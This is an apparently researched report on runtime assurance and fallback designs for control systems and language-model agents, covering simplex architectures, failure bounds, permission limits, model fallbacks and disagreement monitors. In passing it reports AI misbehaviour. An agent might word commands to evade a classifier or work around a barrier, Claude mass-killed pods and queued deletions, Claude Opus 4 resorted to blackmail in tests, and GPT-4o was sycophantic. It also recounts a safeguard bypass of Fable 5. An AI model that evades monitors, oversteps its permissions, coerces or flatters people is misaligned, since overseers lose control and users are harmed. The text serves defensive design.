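In the original simplex design, the trusted controller stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the primary controller. Phan's Neural Simplex returns control automatically, and retrains the primary, a neural network, while it is out of action. During that time the primary still proposes commands, which the system doesn't carry out, and a learning algorithm penalises any that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

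Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that drives at up to 0.8 m/s among 12 round obstacles. The trusted controller stops the rover, picks a clear direction at random and drives off that way. When the rover is at full speed, the trusted controller takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. To prevent constant switching, it gives control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

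The trusted controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network went through about 71,000 retraining updates during those periods. Phan and colleagues tested the network without a backup from 1,000 starting points, both before and after retraining. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed one in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Another three million samples of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles never moved, so some of the improvement may come from learning that particular course. The improvement also wasn't steady, and after 20,000 updates the network's average score was slightly lower than at the start.

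Their other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The trusted controller can only switch the pump off and cannot remove insulin from the body, so a dose is unrecoverable if blood sugar would later fall too low even with the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a badly trained network. The trusted controller intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs, but in none of the remaining 9,600. In tests without a backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none.

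How the primary is trained also matters. On a pendulum-balancing task, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and let the network learn only from the replacement. After training, the network proposed an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs. Networks penalized for unrecoverable commands never proposed one. A primary trained the first way may be dangerous if the fallback is removed.

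Retraining doesn't have to delay the handover much. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), a laptop finished retraining an average of 0.285 milliseconds after it was safe to hand back control, less than a tenth of the interval between commands.

Retraining a language model this way would be riskier. The rover's alarm depends on a measured distance, so a network that learns to avoid the alarm also learns to avoid the obstacle. If the alarm comes from a classifier that reads an agent's commands, the agent might learn to word its commands so that the classifier misses them.

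### Black-Box Simplex: checking each plan as it comes

For many systems, engineers have no direct way to prove that a backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not need that proof. The monitor checks a complete escape plan before it accepts any command, so neither the main controller nor the backup has to be correct.

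In the braking example, the backup controller would propose a plan at every decision to carry out the primary's command for 0.1 s and then brake to a halt. The monitor simulates the plan. If the vehicle stops short of the obstacle in the simulation, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the vehicle would hit the obstacle, or if the simulation takes too long, the system continues with the plan it stored earlier. As long as the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one to fall back on, whatever the two controllers propose.

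Mehmood and colleagues tested this in a simulation of F-16 aircraft all flying towards the centre of a circle. For the backup, they adapted neural networks from a two-aircraft collision-avoidance system to work with larger groups. They set the minimum separation at 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
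|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both arrangements were safe, but the networks alone forced the aircraft into much larger detours. The monitor in Black-Box Simplex overrode the primary only as much as the separation rule required.

In another test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and no two robots came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7. Both controllers used the same optimisation method and the same formula for keeping robots apart, so they had little design diversity. The robots stayed safe because the monitor checked every plan against its own simulation. If both controllers often fail together, such a system remains safe but may never finish its task.

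This approach depends on a simulation that is both accurate and fast. A margin of half a foot between 15 aircraft is convincing only if the model predicts their movements almost perfectly. For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also allowed for uncertain positions and outside disturbances, and computing all the places each robot might reach took about two milliseconds. Aircraft are harder to simulate quickly. The F-16 model ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a laptop simulating 15 in turn could cover only about the next seven seconds of flight in each two-second decision period. A real system would need faster code or more processors.

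### When the replacement may have no faults at all

The joint failure rate of two ordinary systems depends on their individual failure rates and the covariance between their failures. Littlewood and Rushby avoid needing the covariance by using the probability that the replacement has any fault at all, rather than its failure rate.

The question came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

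Littlewood and Rushby call a system "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let p_A be the primary's failure rate and p_B the probability that the replacement is not perfect. Both can fail on the same input only if the primary fails and the replacement is imperfect, so:

joint failure rate ≤ p_A × p_B

If the primary fails on one input in 1,000 and the replacement has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

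p_B is the probability that the replacement contains a fault, not the rate at which it fails, so this is not the multiplication that the experiments discredited. Whether the replacement contains a fault was settled when it was built and doesn't depend on the input. A hard input can make two faulty programs fail together, but it can't put a fault into a perfect one. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares this to drawing balls from two urns, one holding all possible inputs and the other all the programs a team might have written. The draw from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other.

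The bound assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect replacement fails every time the primary does, so it does not rely on the two failing independently.

Suppose 100 replacements are built to the same standard and one has a fault. The two systems fail together on up to one input in 1,000 if the replacement is the faulty one, and never otherwise. The average across all 100 is at most one in 100,000, which is the calculated bound. But a designer has only one replacement, and if it is the faulty one, the true rate could be 100 times that bound. Installing copies of it in many vehicles doesn't spread the risk, because every copy has the same fault.

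Engineers can support a low value of p_B by keeping the program small, proving mathematically that it meets its specification and testing it without seeing a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developers must then replace the whole program.

In a standby arrangement, the claim must also cover the monitor and the switch, because a fault-free replacement doesn't help if they fail to activate it. If the monitor, the switch and the replacement each have a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that at least one does is no more than 3%, so the bound rises to 0.00003.

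### Doubts that affect both numbers

In practice nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and evidence about one can change an assessor's view of the other. If the primary fails in testing, the assessor may doubt that the engineers understood the requirements, and so think a fault in the replacement is more likely too.

Suppose an assessor thinks the engineers are equally likely to have understood the task well or badly. If they understood it well, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002, and if they understood it badly, the values are 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the two products is 0.0000164, 64% more than the product of the averages.

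Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that some shared mistake defeats both systems:

joint failure rate ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 0.00001 for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors use for shared causes. This doubles the bound in the example to about 0.00002. The bound also can't fall below C. If p_A and p_B were both 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000.

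Another approach, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, requires no assumption about how the two beliefs are related. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that p_B is below 0.0001 can be at least 85% confident that the joint failure rate is below one in 100 million, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. The result is a level of confidence in that bound, not an average failure rate.

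Testing raises a further difficulty, because a long run without failures can't distinguish a perfect program from one that fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure rate below some tiny value ε. If p_B now stands for the chance that the replacement is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

joint failure rate ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

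For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 0.0001 gives 99% confidence that the replacement will never fail. But with the earlier values of p_A and p_B, this ε raises the bound to about 0.00011, roughly 11 times the bound for a perfect replacement. With an ε of 0.000001, the bound is 0.000011, nearly as low as for a perfect replacement.

### Perfect at the wrong task

A perfect monitor can still cause harm if its designers chose the wrong thing to monitor. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 was in a series of stalls and rolling faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor correctly registered the roll, but its designers had assumed that such a reading must be false, so it triggered a reset, as specified, that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays.

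Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring the conditions that the whole system's safety depends on, rather than whether each component meets its specification. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge issued correct pump commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. A monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

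### What carries over to language-model agents

A vehicle's stopping distance follows from physics, but no formula shows whether an email will mislead a customer. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that correct behaviour for general-purpose agents is hard even to specify, let alone check. They still argue for external checks and against relying on the model's own training, and they note that ordinary software can check some work that only an AI can produce.

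Some of the harm an agent can do has a measurable limit. Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 on rented computers, and a program checks the bill every ten minutes and takes five minutes to shut everything down. If the agent can run at most 50 computers at $3 an hour each, it can spend another 50 × $3 × ¼ = $37.50 in those 15 minutes, so the program has to start the shutdown once the bill reaches $962.50. If the bill is an hour out of date, the threshold falls to $812.50.

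The quota of 50 computers serves the same purpose as the limit on acceleration in the braking example. Without a quota, no threshold would be safe, because the agent could start any number of computers just after a check. Besides blocking particular actions, permission limits cap the harm the agent can do between checks, which makes it possible to define a recoverable state.

Similarly, a deleted file can be recovered as long as a recent copy exists that the agent can't alter. In the Anthropic incident, where Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, a fixed cap on pods per session would have limited the damage without any judgement about Claude's reasons.

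| Simple control | What an ordinary program can enforce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | The agent deletes only files that have a saved copy | Harm that nobody thought to write a rule about |
| Permission limit | The agent writes to one folder and pays only listed suppliers | False figures in the right folder; too large a payment to a listed supplier |
| Fixed refusal | The user gets one prepared message | A user with an urgent need gets no help |
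| Safe stop | The agent loses its credentials and its processes halt | Work stays half done, and sent messages stay sent |

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) rates permission control as strong protection against an agent acting outside its permitted range, but not against abuse within that range. The strong rating assumes that every action passes through the control point.

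Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. An agent might be allowed to read customer files and to post on a public website, and a rule that checks each action separately would let it publish the files. A stricter rule could block all public posts once the agent has opened a confidential file, until a person clears the session. A short program can enforce this rule, but the rule is crude, so it will also block many harmless posts and limit the agent's useful work.

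A refusal counts as a simple replacement only if an ordinary program sends it. If the primary model writes the refusal, it still controls the output. A safe stop has to halt everything the agent has started. Claude had also queued deletions, and ending its session might not have cancelled them. The stop program therefore needs its own record, which the primary can't edit, of the queued jobs, scheduled tasks and other agents that the primary has started.

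Black-Box Simplex has a rough equivalent for some digital work. Before an agent changes a database, a program could run the change on a copy, check that no records are missing and confirm that a prepared undo script restores the original data. If any check fails, the program leaves the real database unchanged. This method works only where the copy behaves like the original, so it can't test how a customer will respond to an offer.

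### How far the bound applies to agents

The possibly perfect bound also holds for an agent, but only for harm that the rules describe. Suppose an unguarded agent would do serious harm in one job in 1,000, the rules describe 60% of that harm, and the program that enforces them has a 1% chance of having a fault. The probability of serious harm per job is then at most 0.0004 + 0.0006 × 0.01, or about 0.0004. Proving the program perfect would hardly change this figure, while extending the rules to cover 80% of the harm would roughly halve it. Once the program is modestly reliable, finding missing rules is a better use of effort than making it more reliable.

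An agent can also break the assumption that allows the multiplication, which is that the primary fails at the same rate whether or not the replacement has a fault. That is reasonable for a reactor, but an agent that meets a barrier may look for a way round it. Suppose it attempts something harmful in one job in 1,000 when the rules have no gap, but in one job in 50 when they have one. Tests with sound rules would give a p_A of 0.001, but the bound should use the rate when there is a gap, 0.02. The bound is then 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, which is 20 times higher. To estimate p_A, testers should deliberately leave some gaps open in a setting where the agent can do no real damage.

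Some rules require a judgement that no short program can make, such as whether a message contains medical advice. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking an AI's work will often take more AI. A language model can be useful in that role, but nobody can plausibly claim it is perfect, so the designer has to go back to measuring how often it fails on the same cases as the primary.

### Leaving time for someone to finish the job

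For most agent work, a simple controller is only a temporary replacement that keeps things safe until another model or a person takes over. It can keep a database stable or block a payment, but it can't complete the migration or find out whom the company should have paid.

The switching rule can take the rest of the mission into account. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a command would cause a crash, and also whether the vehicle could still pass its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget.

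A monitor could apply the same test to an office agent. Suppose an agent is preparing a payroll due at 17:00, and a clerk would need three hours to do it by hand, so the clerk has to start by 14:00. If the monitor checks every ten minutes and handing over the files takes another ten, it should call the clerk at the 13:40 check unless the payroll is finished, because waiting until 13:50 would leave no spare time.

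## Falling back to an older or weaker language model

Another language model can usually finish an agent's job, whereas a simple controller leaves most of it undone. Anthropic and OpenAI already switch automatically to one of their own older models when someone sends a risky request to one of their strongest models. The user's request triggers these switches, rather than anything the model did wrong, so they are only a partial guide to replacing a primary model that misbehaves.

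### One request to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use because of its skill at hacking and biology. Anthropic considers Fable fit for general release because of its classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers.

Suppose a programmer using one of Anthropic's apps asked Fable 5 at launch to write an exploit for a software flaw. The request went through these steps:

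1. A classifier flagged it as offensive cybersecurity, either before Fable began its answer or partway through.
2. Fable stopped, and the system sent the conversation to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model.
3. Opus 4.8, which has safeguards of its own, answered or refused.
4. The user saw a notice about the switch, with the name of the model that answered.
5. Opus handled the rest of the conversation unless the user switched back.

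Software that called Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) got only a refusal and a reason when a request was blocked, unless that request named a fallback model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that no account-wide setting turns the fallback on. A retry button or a subagent that builds its own requests can easily leave it out.

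The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. Someone who hides a paragraph about exploits in a web page could make another user's agent switch to the weaker model. This matters little here because Anthropic found Fable and Opus 4.8 about equally resistant to attacks on agents, but it would matter more if the fallback were easier to hijack than the primary.

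Anthropic now chooses the replacement model by topic, as described in its help pages for the Fable models and in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Risky biology | Building frontier language models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback, request blocked |
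| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback, request blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback, older safeguards apply | No fallback | No fallback, request blocked |

Opus 5 can take over biology requests because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable at the long research projects that could lead to serious harm. Its hacking skills are a greater concern, so Anthropic makes it pass some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is newer, but it doesn't replace either model as a fallback because its biology skills have grown enough to need the kind of classifier Fable has. In effect, each request goes to the newest model that Anthropic believes lacks the dangerous skill.

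Under that rule, false alarms hurt users more as the primary model improves and the fallback stays the same. Fable 5.2 still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, the same fallback that Fable 5 used at launch.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI set up a similar arrangement four months before Anthropic. It released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with extra safeguards because it believed the model had crossed a new threshold of cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). Classifiers looked for suspicious activity, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sent flagged requests to the older GPT-5.2. Security professionals could verify their identity to get the newer model back.

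OpenAI apparently made some of the early switches without notifying users. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a statement that OpenAI still planned to add notifications about the rerouting. Under a different rule for the API, also quoted in the thread, customers whose suspicious traffic exceeded a threshold could temporarily lose access to the model and get an error.

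OpenAI still handles API traffic in roughly this way. In *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the later GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber models, OpenAI says it may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity. Limiting access resembles a safe stop more than a fallback. OpenAI expects the API checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, and says Codex has different safeguards.

### How often the switch happens

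When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Some reports gave a figure of 0.05% of queries, which does not appear in Anthropic's launch announcement. The two figures are compatible. If sessions averaged 100 requests and 5% of sessions had one fallback each, 0.05% of requests would fall back.

Other published rates look contradictory only because they count different things.

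| Figure for Fable 5 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% of sessions | Sessions with a fallback, in Anthropic's early data |
| About 0.03% of traffic | Anthropic's estimate for its original limits on requests about building frontier language models |
| About 8% of tasks | Fallbacks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its index of ten benchmarks |
| About 35% of tasks | Tasks refused in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent jobs |
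| Nearly 100% of questions | Biology and cybersecurity questions refused in tests by the firm Vals AI |

The last three rates come from DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. They are high because the benchmarks contain many science questions, which ordinary users seldom ask. A hospital or security company should expect rates closer to the testers' than to Anthropic's average.

None of these figures gives the share of alarms that were false. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, most of them harmless. The day after the release, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and was downgraded to a fallback model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*).

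In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, and that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones (those that could serve either medicine or weapons). If that is right, most of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard.

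Many of the other 15 probably also came from people with good intentions. A vaccine researcher who asks about a virus still gets Opus 5. In that case the classifier has worked as Anthropic designed it, even though the user meant no harm. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on whether one judges the request or the user's intent.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, false alarms first rose, because a classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5.1 then reduced them to below their level at Fable 5's launch, though Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Opus 5 screens requests in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model judges only the requests that the probe flags.

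A false alarm does little damage if the replacement can do the job nearly as well. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% with the fallback turned on and 56% when it counted refusals as failures, so the fallback, Opus 4.8, correctly answered about 38% of all the questions in Fable's place. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where Opus did some or all of the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap, but a weaker model will probably fall further behind on long jobs than on single questions.

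### The dispute over hidden safeguards

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to treat requests about building frontier language models differently from other requests. According to the original system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

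Anthropic restricted these requests because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. It hid the restriction because a visible safeguard takes time to make robust, since people can probe it until they find a way past it. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms.

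The objections were also of two kinds. Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball objected to the secrecy. Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion", and Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports his argument that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

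The day after the release, Anthropic apologised for the secrecy, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. It kept the restriction, so Howard's objection still applies. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic's concern about probing is serious because an attacker who sees every block can reword the request until it gets through. But hiding blocks also keeps honest users from rewording requests that were flagged by mistake or reporting the error, and Anthropic relies on such reports to correct its classifiers. Hidden limits also make measurements unreliable, since a company comparing Fable with other candidates for a replacement might record a deliberately weakened answer as the best Fable could do. A designer worried about probing could announce every switch but keep the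 exact trigger secret.

Anyone investigating a bad result from an unattended agent needs a record of which model ran at each step, not just an on-screen notice of the switch. During the tests of Fable 5, Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. In the API, answers carry no marker on later turns that go straight to the fallback, and Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record, which lists the models that ran.

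### Protection from doing less

These fallbacks protect against misuse because the second model is worse at the dangerous task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, but wherever Fable's classifiers trigger, Fable scores about the same as Opus 4.8.

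This kind of protection works even if the two models' failures are not independent. Suppose attackers send 1,000 requests, and a model fails whenever it gives them what they want. The strong model would complete 600 of the requests and the weak one only 50, all of them among the 600, which is the greatest possible overlap. If the classifier catches every request, the fallback still prevents 550 of the 600 failures because the weak model is less capable. If the failures were independent, the weak model would complete 5% of the 600, or 30, so independence would prevent only 20 more failures.

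This protection does not cover the 50 requests that the weak model can complete, and an incident in June shows why that matters. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of this, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models on June 12. Some US organisations had Mythos 5 back by June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

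Anthropic took this as evidence that the bypass had exposed no special ability, which seems fair. But its new classifier sends such requests to Opus 4.8, which can also do the work. Any protection against these requests therefore has to come from Opus's own safeguards rather than from the switch itself.

A weaker model's lower ability makes it less useful as a fallback for ordinary mistakes. If the strong model fails on 100 jobs in 1,000 and the weak one fails on 200, including the same 100, the fallback repairs none of the failures. In practice, a weaker model sometimes succeeds where a stronger one fails. Still, a fallback that works well against misuse may be nearly useless when the primary model makes an ordinary mistake.

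A primary model with bad intentions falls between these cases. A weaker replacement would probably be worse at hiding what it does or getting round a monitor, so it could do less damage, but it might be just as likely to try. Anthropic found in automated tests that Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.8. Those results give no reason to expect the model itself to behave better after a switch from Fable to Opus, even if the switch reduces misuse.

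### When the model itself is the problem

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because of how it behaved. An update that finished rolling out on April 25 had made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

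OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this reward had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

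By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which reduced the harm within hours. On Monday it began returning all GPT-4o traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Patching the faulty model first was sensible because the replacement could not take over everywhere at once.

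The rollback suited this fault unusually well because the behaviour had arrived with a known update, and the previous version, which the public had used for a long time, was still available. OpenAI could act before finding out which of its changes was responsible. The replacement didn't have to differ much from the primary model, as long as it predated the change.

Going back to the earlier GPT-4o removed the increase in sycophancy but not the underlying tendency. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, had already found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The earlier GPT-4o would have been a poor replacement if OpenAI had wanted to eliminate sycophancy.

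Switching to an older model might not fix a fault caused by the model's instructions. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed outdated instructions, which an update had put back into use for 16 hours, rather than the underlying language model. It then removed the instructions. An older Grok given the same instructions might have behaved the same way, so a designer should check the replacement's instructions as well as its training.

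The replacement need not be older or weaker. In September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon begin sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. It chose reasoning models because, it said, they follow safety guidelines more consistently. If tests on the relevant cases support that claim, it is a better reason to choose a replacement for a misbehaving model than low ability is.

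### What an older model shares with its successor

An older model from the same company shares with the newer one whatever the company has not changed since. The two versions of GPT-4o had nearly everything in common except the latest training. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 differ more, but Anthropic trains its Claude models towards the same written set of values, and some of Fable's training text came from other models. If any of that text came from earlier Claude models, their visible habits could have passed to Fable even without a shared base model.

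Going further back removes more of the recent training, but it can bring back faults that the company has since fixed. Anthropic's system card ranks Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview for good behaviour, about level with Opus 4.8 and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 tests, would be a poor choice for escaping a fault in Fable. The best version to return to is usually the last one before the fault appeared, but the company may not know when that was.

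If nobody knows whether the older version has the same fault, the company can test it on the cases that raised the alarm before giving it any work. For GPT-4o, this test would probably have supported the rollback. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, five Claude models mislabelled transcripts of Claude's refusals. Testing them would have counted against replacing one of the five with another, but a model from another developer could have been a useful replacement.

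## Using disagreement between models as the alarm

Anthropic and OpenAI switch models when a classifier recognises a particular danger, such as a request for an exploit. A designer who can't list the dangers in advance can compare several models instead. A monitor gives them all the same input, measures how far their outputs differ, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it misses any mistake that all the models make, and when real failures are rare, most of its alarms are false.

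The idea is older than today's language models. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained several copies of a neural network on the same data from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. The copies tended to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, such as letters shown to networks trained only on digits. Training several large language models for this purpose would cost too much, so recent studies compare existing models.

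### Measuring how far the answers differ

For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", one measure of disagreement is Gini impurity, the chance that two answers drawn at random from the panel differ. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) applies it to 13 models. If ten of them choose one label and three choose the other, the impurity is 1 − (10/13)² − (3/13)², or about 0.36.

Raw agreement is misleadingly high when one label is rare. Two monitors that each flag 1% of commands, but never the same ones, still agree on 98% of all commands. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) therefore also measures disagreements as a share of the cases that at least one model flagged. For these two monitors, that share is 100%.

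When the models' answers are numbers, the monitor can measure disagreement by the gap between two answers or the standard deviation of several. The designer must choose either a fixed tolerance or a percentage. A fixed tolerance of $50 lets through a tenfold error on a $5 payment, while a tolerance of 1% can raise an alarm over rounding.

With free text, the monitor must first decide whether two answers mean the same thing. It can use a language model to group answers that imply each other, or convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, take the second approach and separate two kinds of variation:

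variation within the primary = 1 − average similarity among its own answers

extra disagreement = average similarity among the primary's own answers − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

If the primary's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.60 to the other models' answers, the variation is 0.05 (1 − 0.95) and the extra disagreement is 0.35 (0.95 − 0.60). The alarm score is their sum, 0.40. Most of that score comes from the extra disagreement, because the primary's answers are consistent with each other but differ from the other models' answers.

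This score works best when a question has one right answer that models word in similar ways. It worked poorly on summaries, because good summaries of the same article can differ widely. Two agents can also do a job well in different ways, so instead of comparing their whole plans, it is probably better to compare specific facts, such as which files would change or who would get paid.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid comparing two texts. A second model reads the primary's answer, and the monitor measures how unlikely each token (a word or part of one) is according to that model. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability. The score is the perplexity:

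perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens)

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 0.1 and the answer's perplexity is 10. Unusual wording also raises perplexity, even when the answer is right.

### Repeated samples or different models

A cheaper arrangement uses only the primary model and asks it the same question several times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ten per question from Claude models on 48 of the questions. Ding's averages imply the following rates for an alarm that goes off when fewer than 80% of the answers agree.

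| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 58% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% | 3% |

The alarm misses most of the two largest models' errors because these models usually give the same answer each time, whether it is right or wrong. GPT-4.1's repeated answers reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Some of this consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions, so shuffling is an easy way to expose false certainty.

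*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) asked four small models factual questions three times each. In three of the models, between 59% and 77% of the errors were wrong answers that the model repeated. Comparing a model's answers to the same question can hardly detect these errors, almost by definition, but they were also harder to detect with measures that did not use the repetition. Another model may vary its answers to those questions, though. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, both failed on 347 questions. LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 248 of these, and Dream did so on only 67 of the 248.

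Ding's small comparison across companies also suggests that a second model exposes more errors than repeated samples from the first. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models answered 46 of the same questions, and GPT-4.1 was probably wrong on about 24. On that estimate, comparing its answers with those of Claude Opus 4.7 would have exposed about 18 of the errors, compared with 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about seven for GPT-4.1's own repeated samples.

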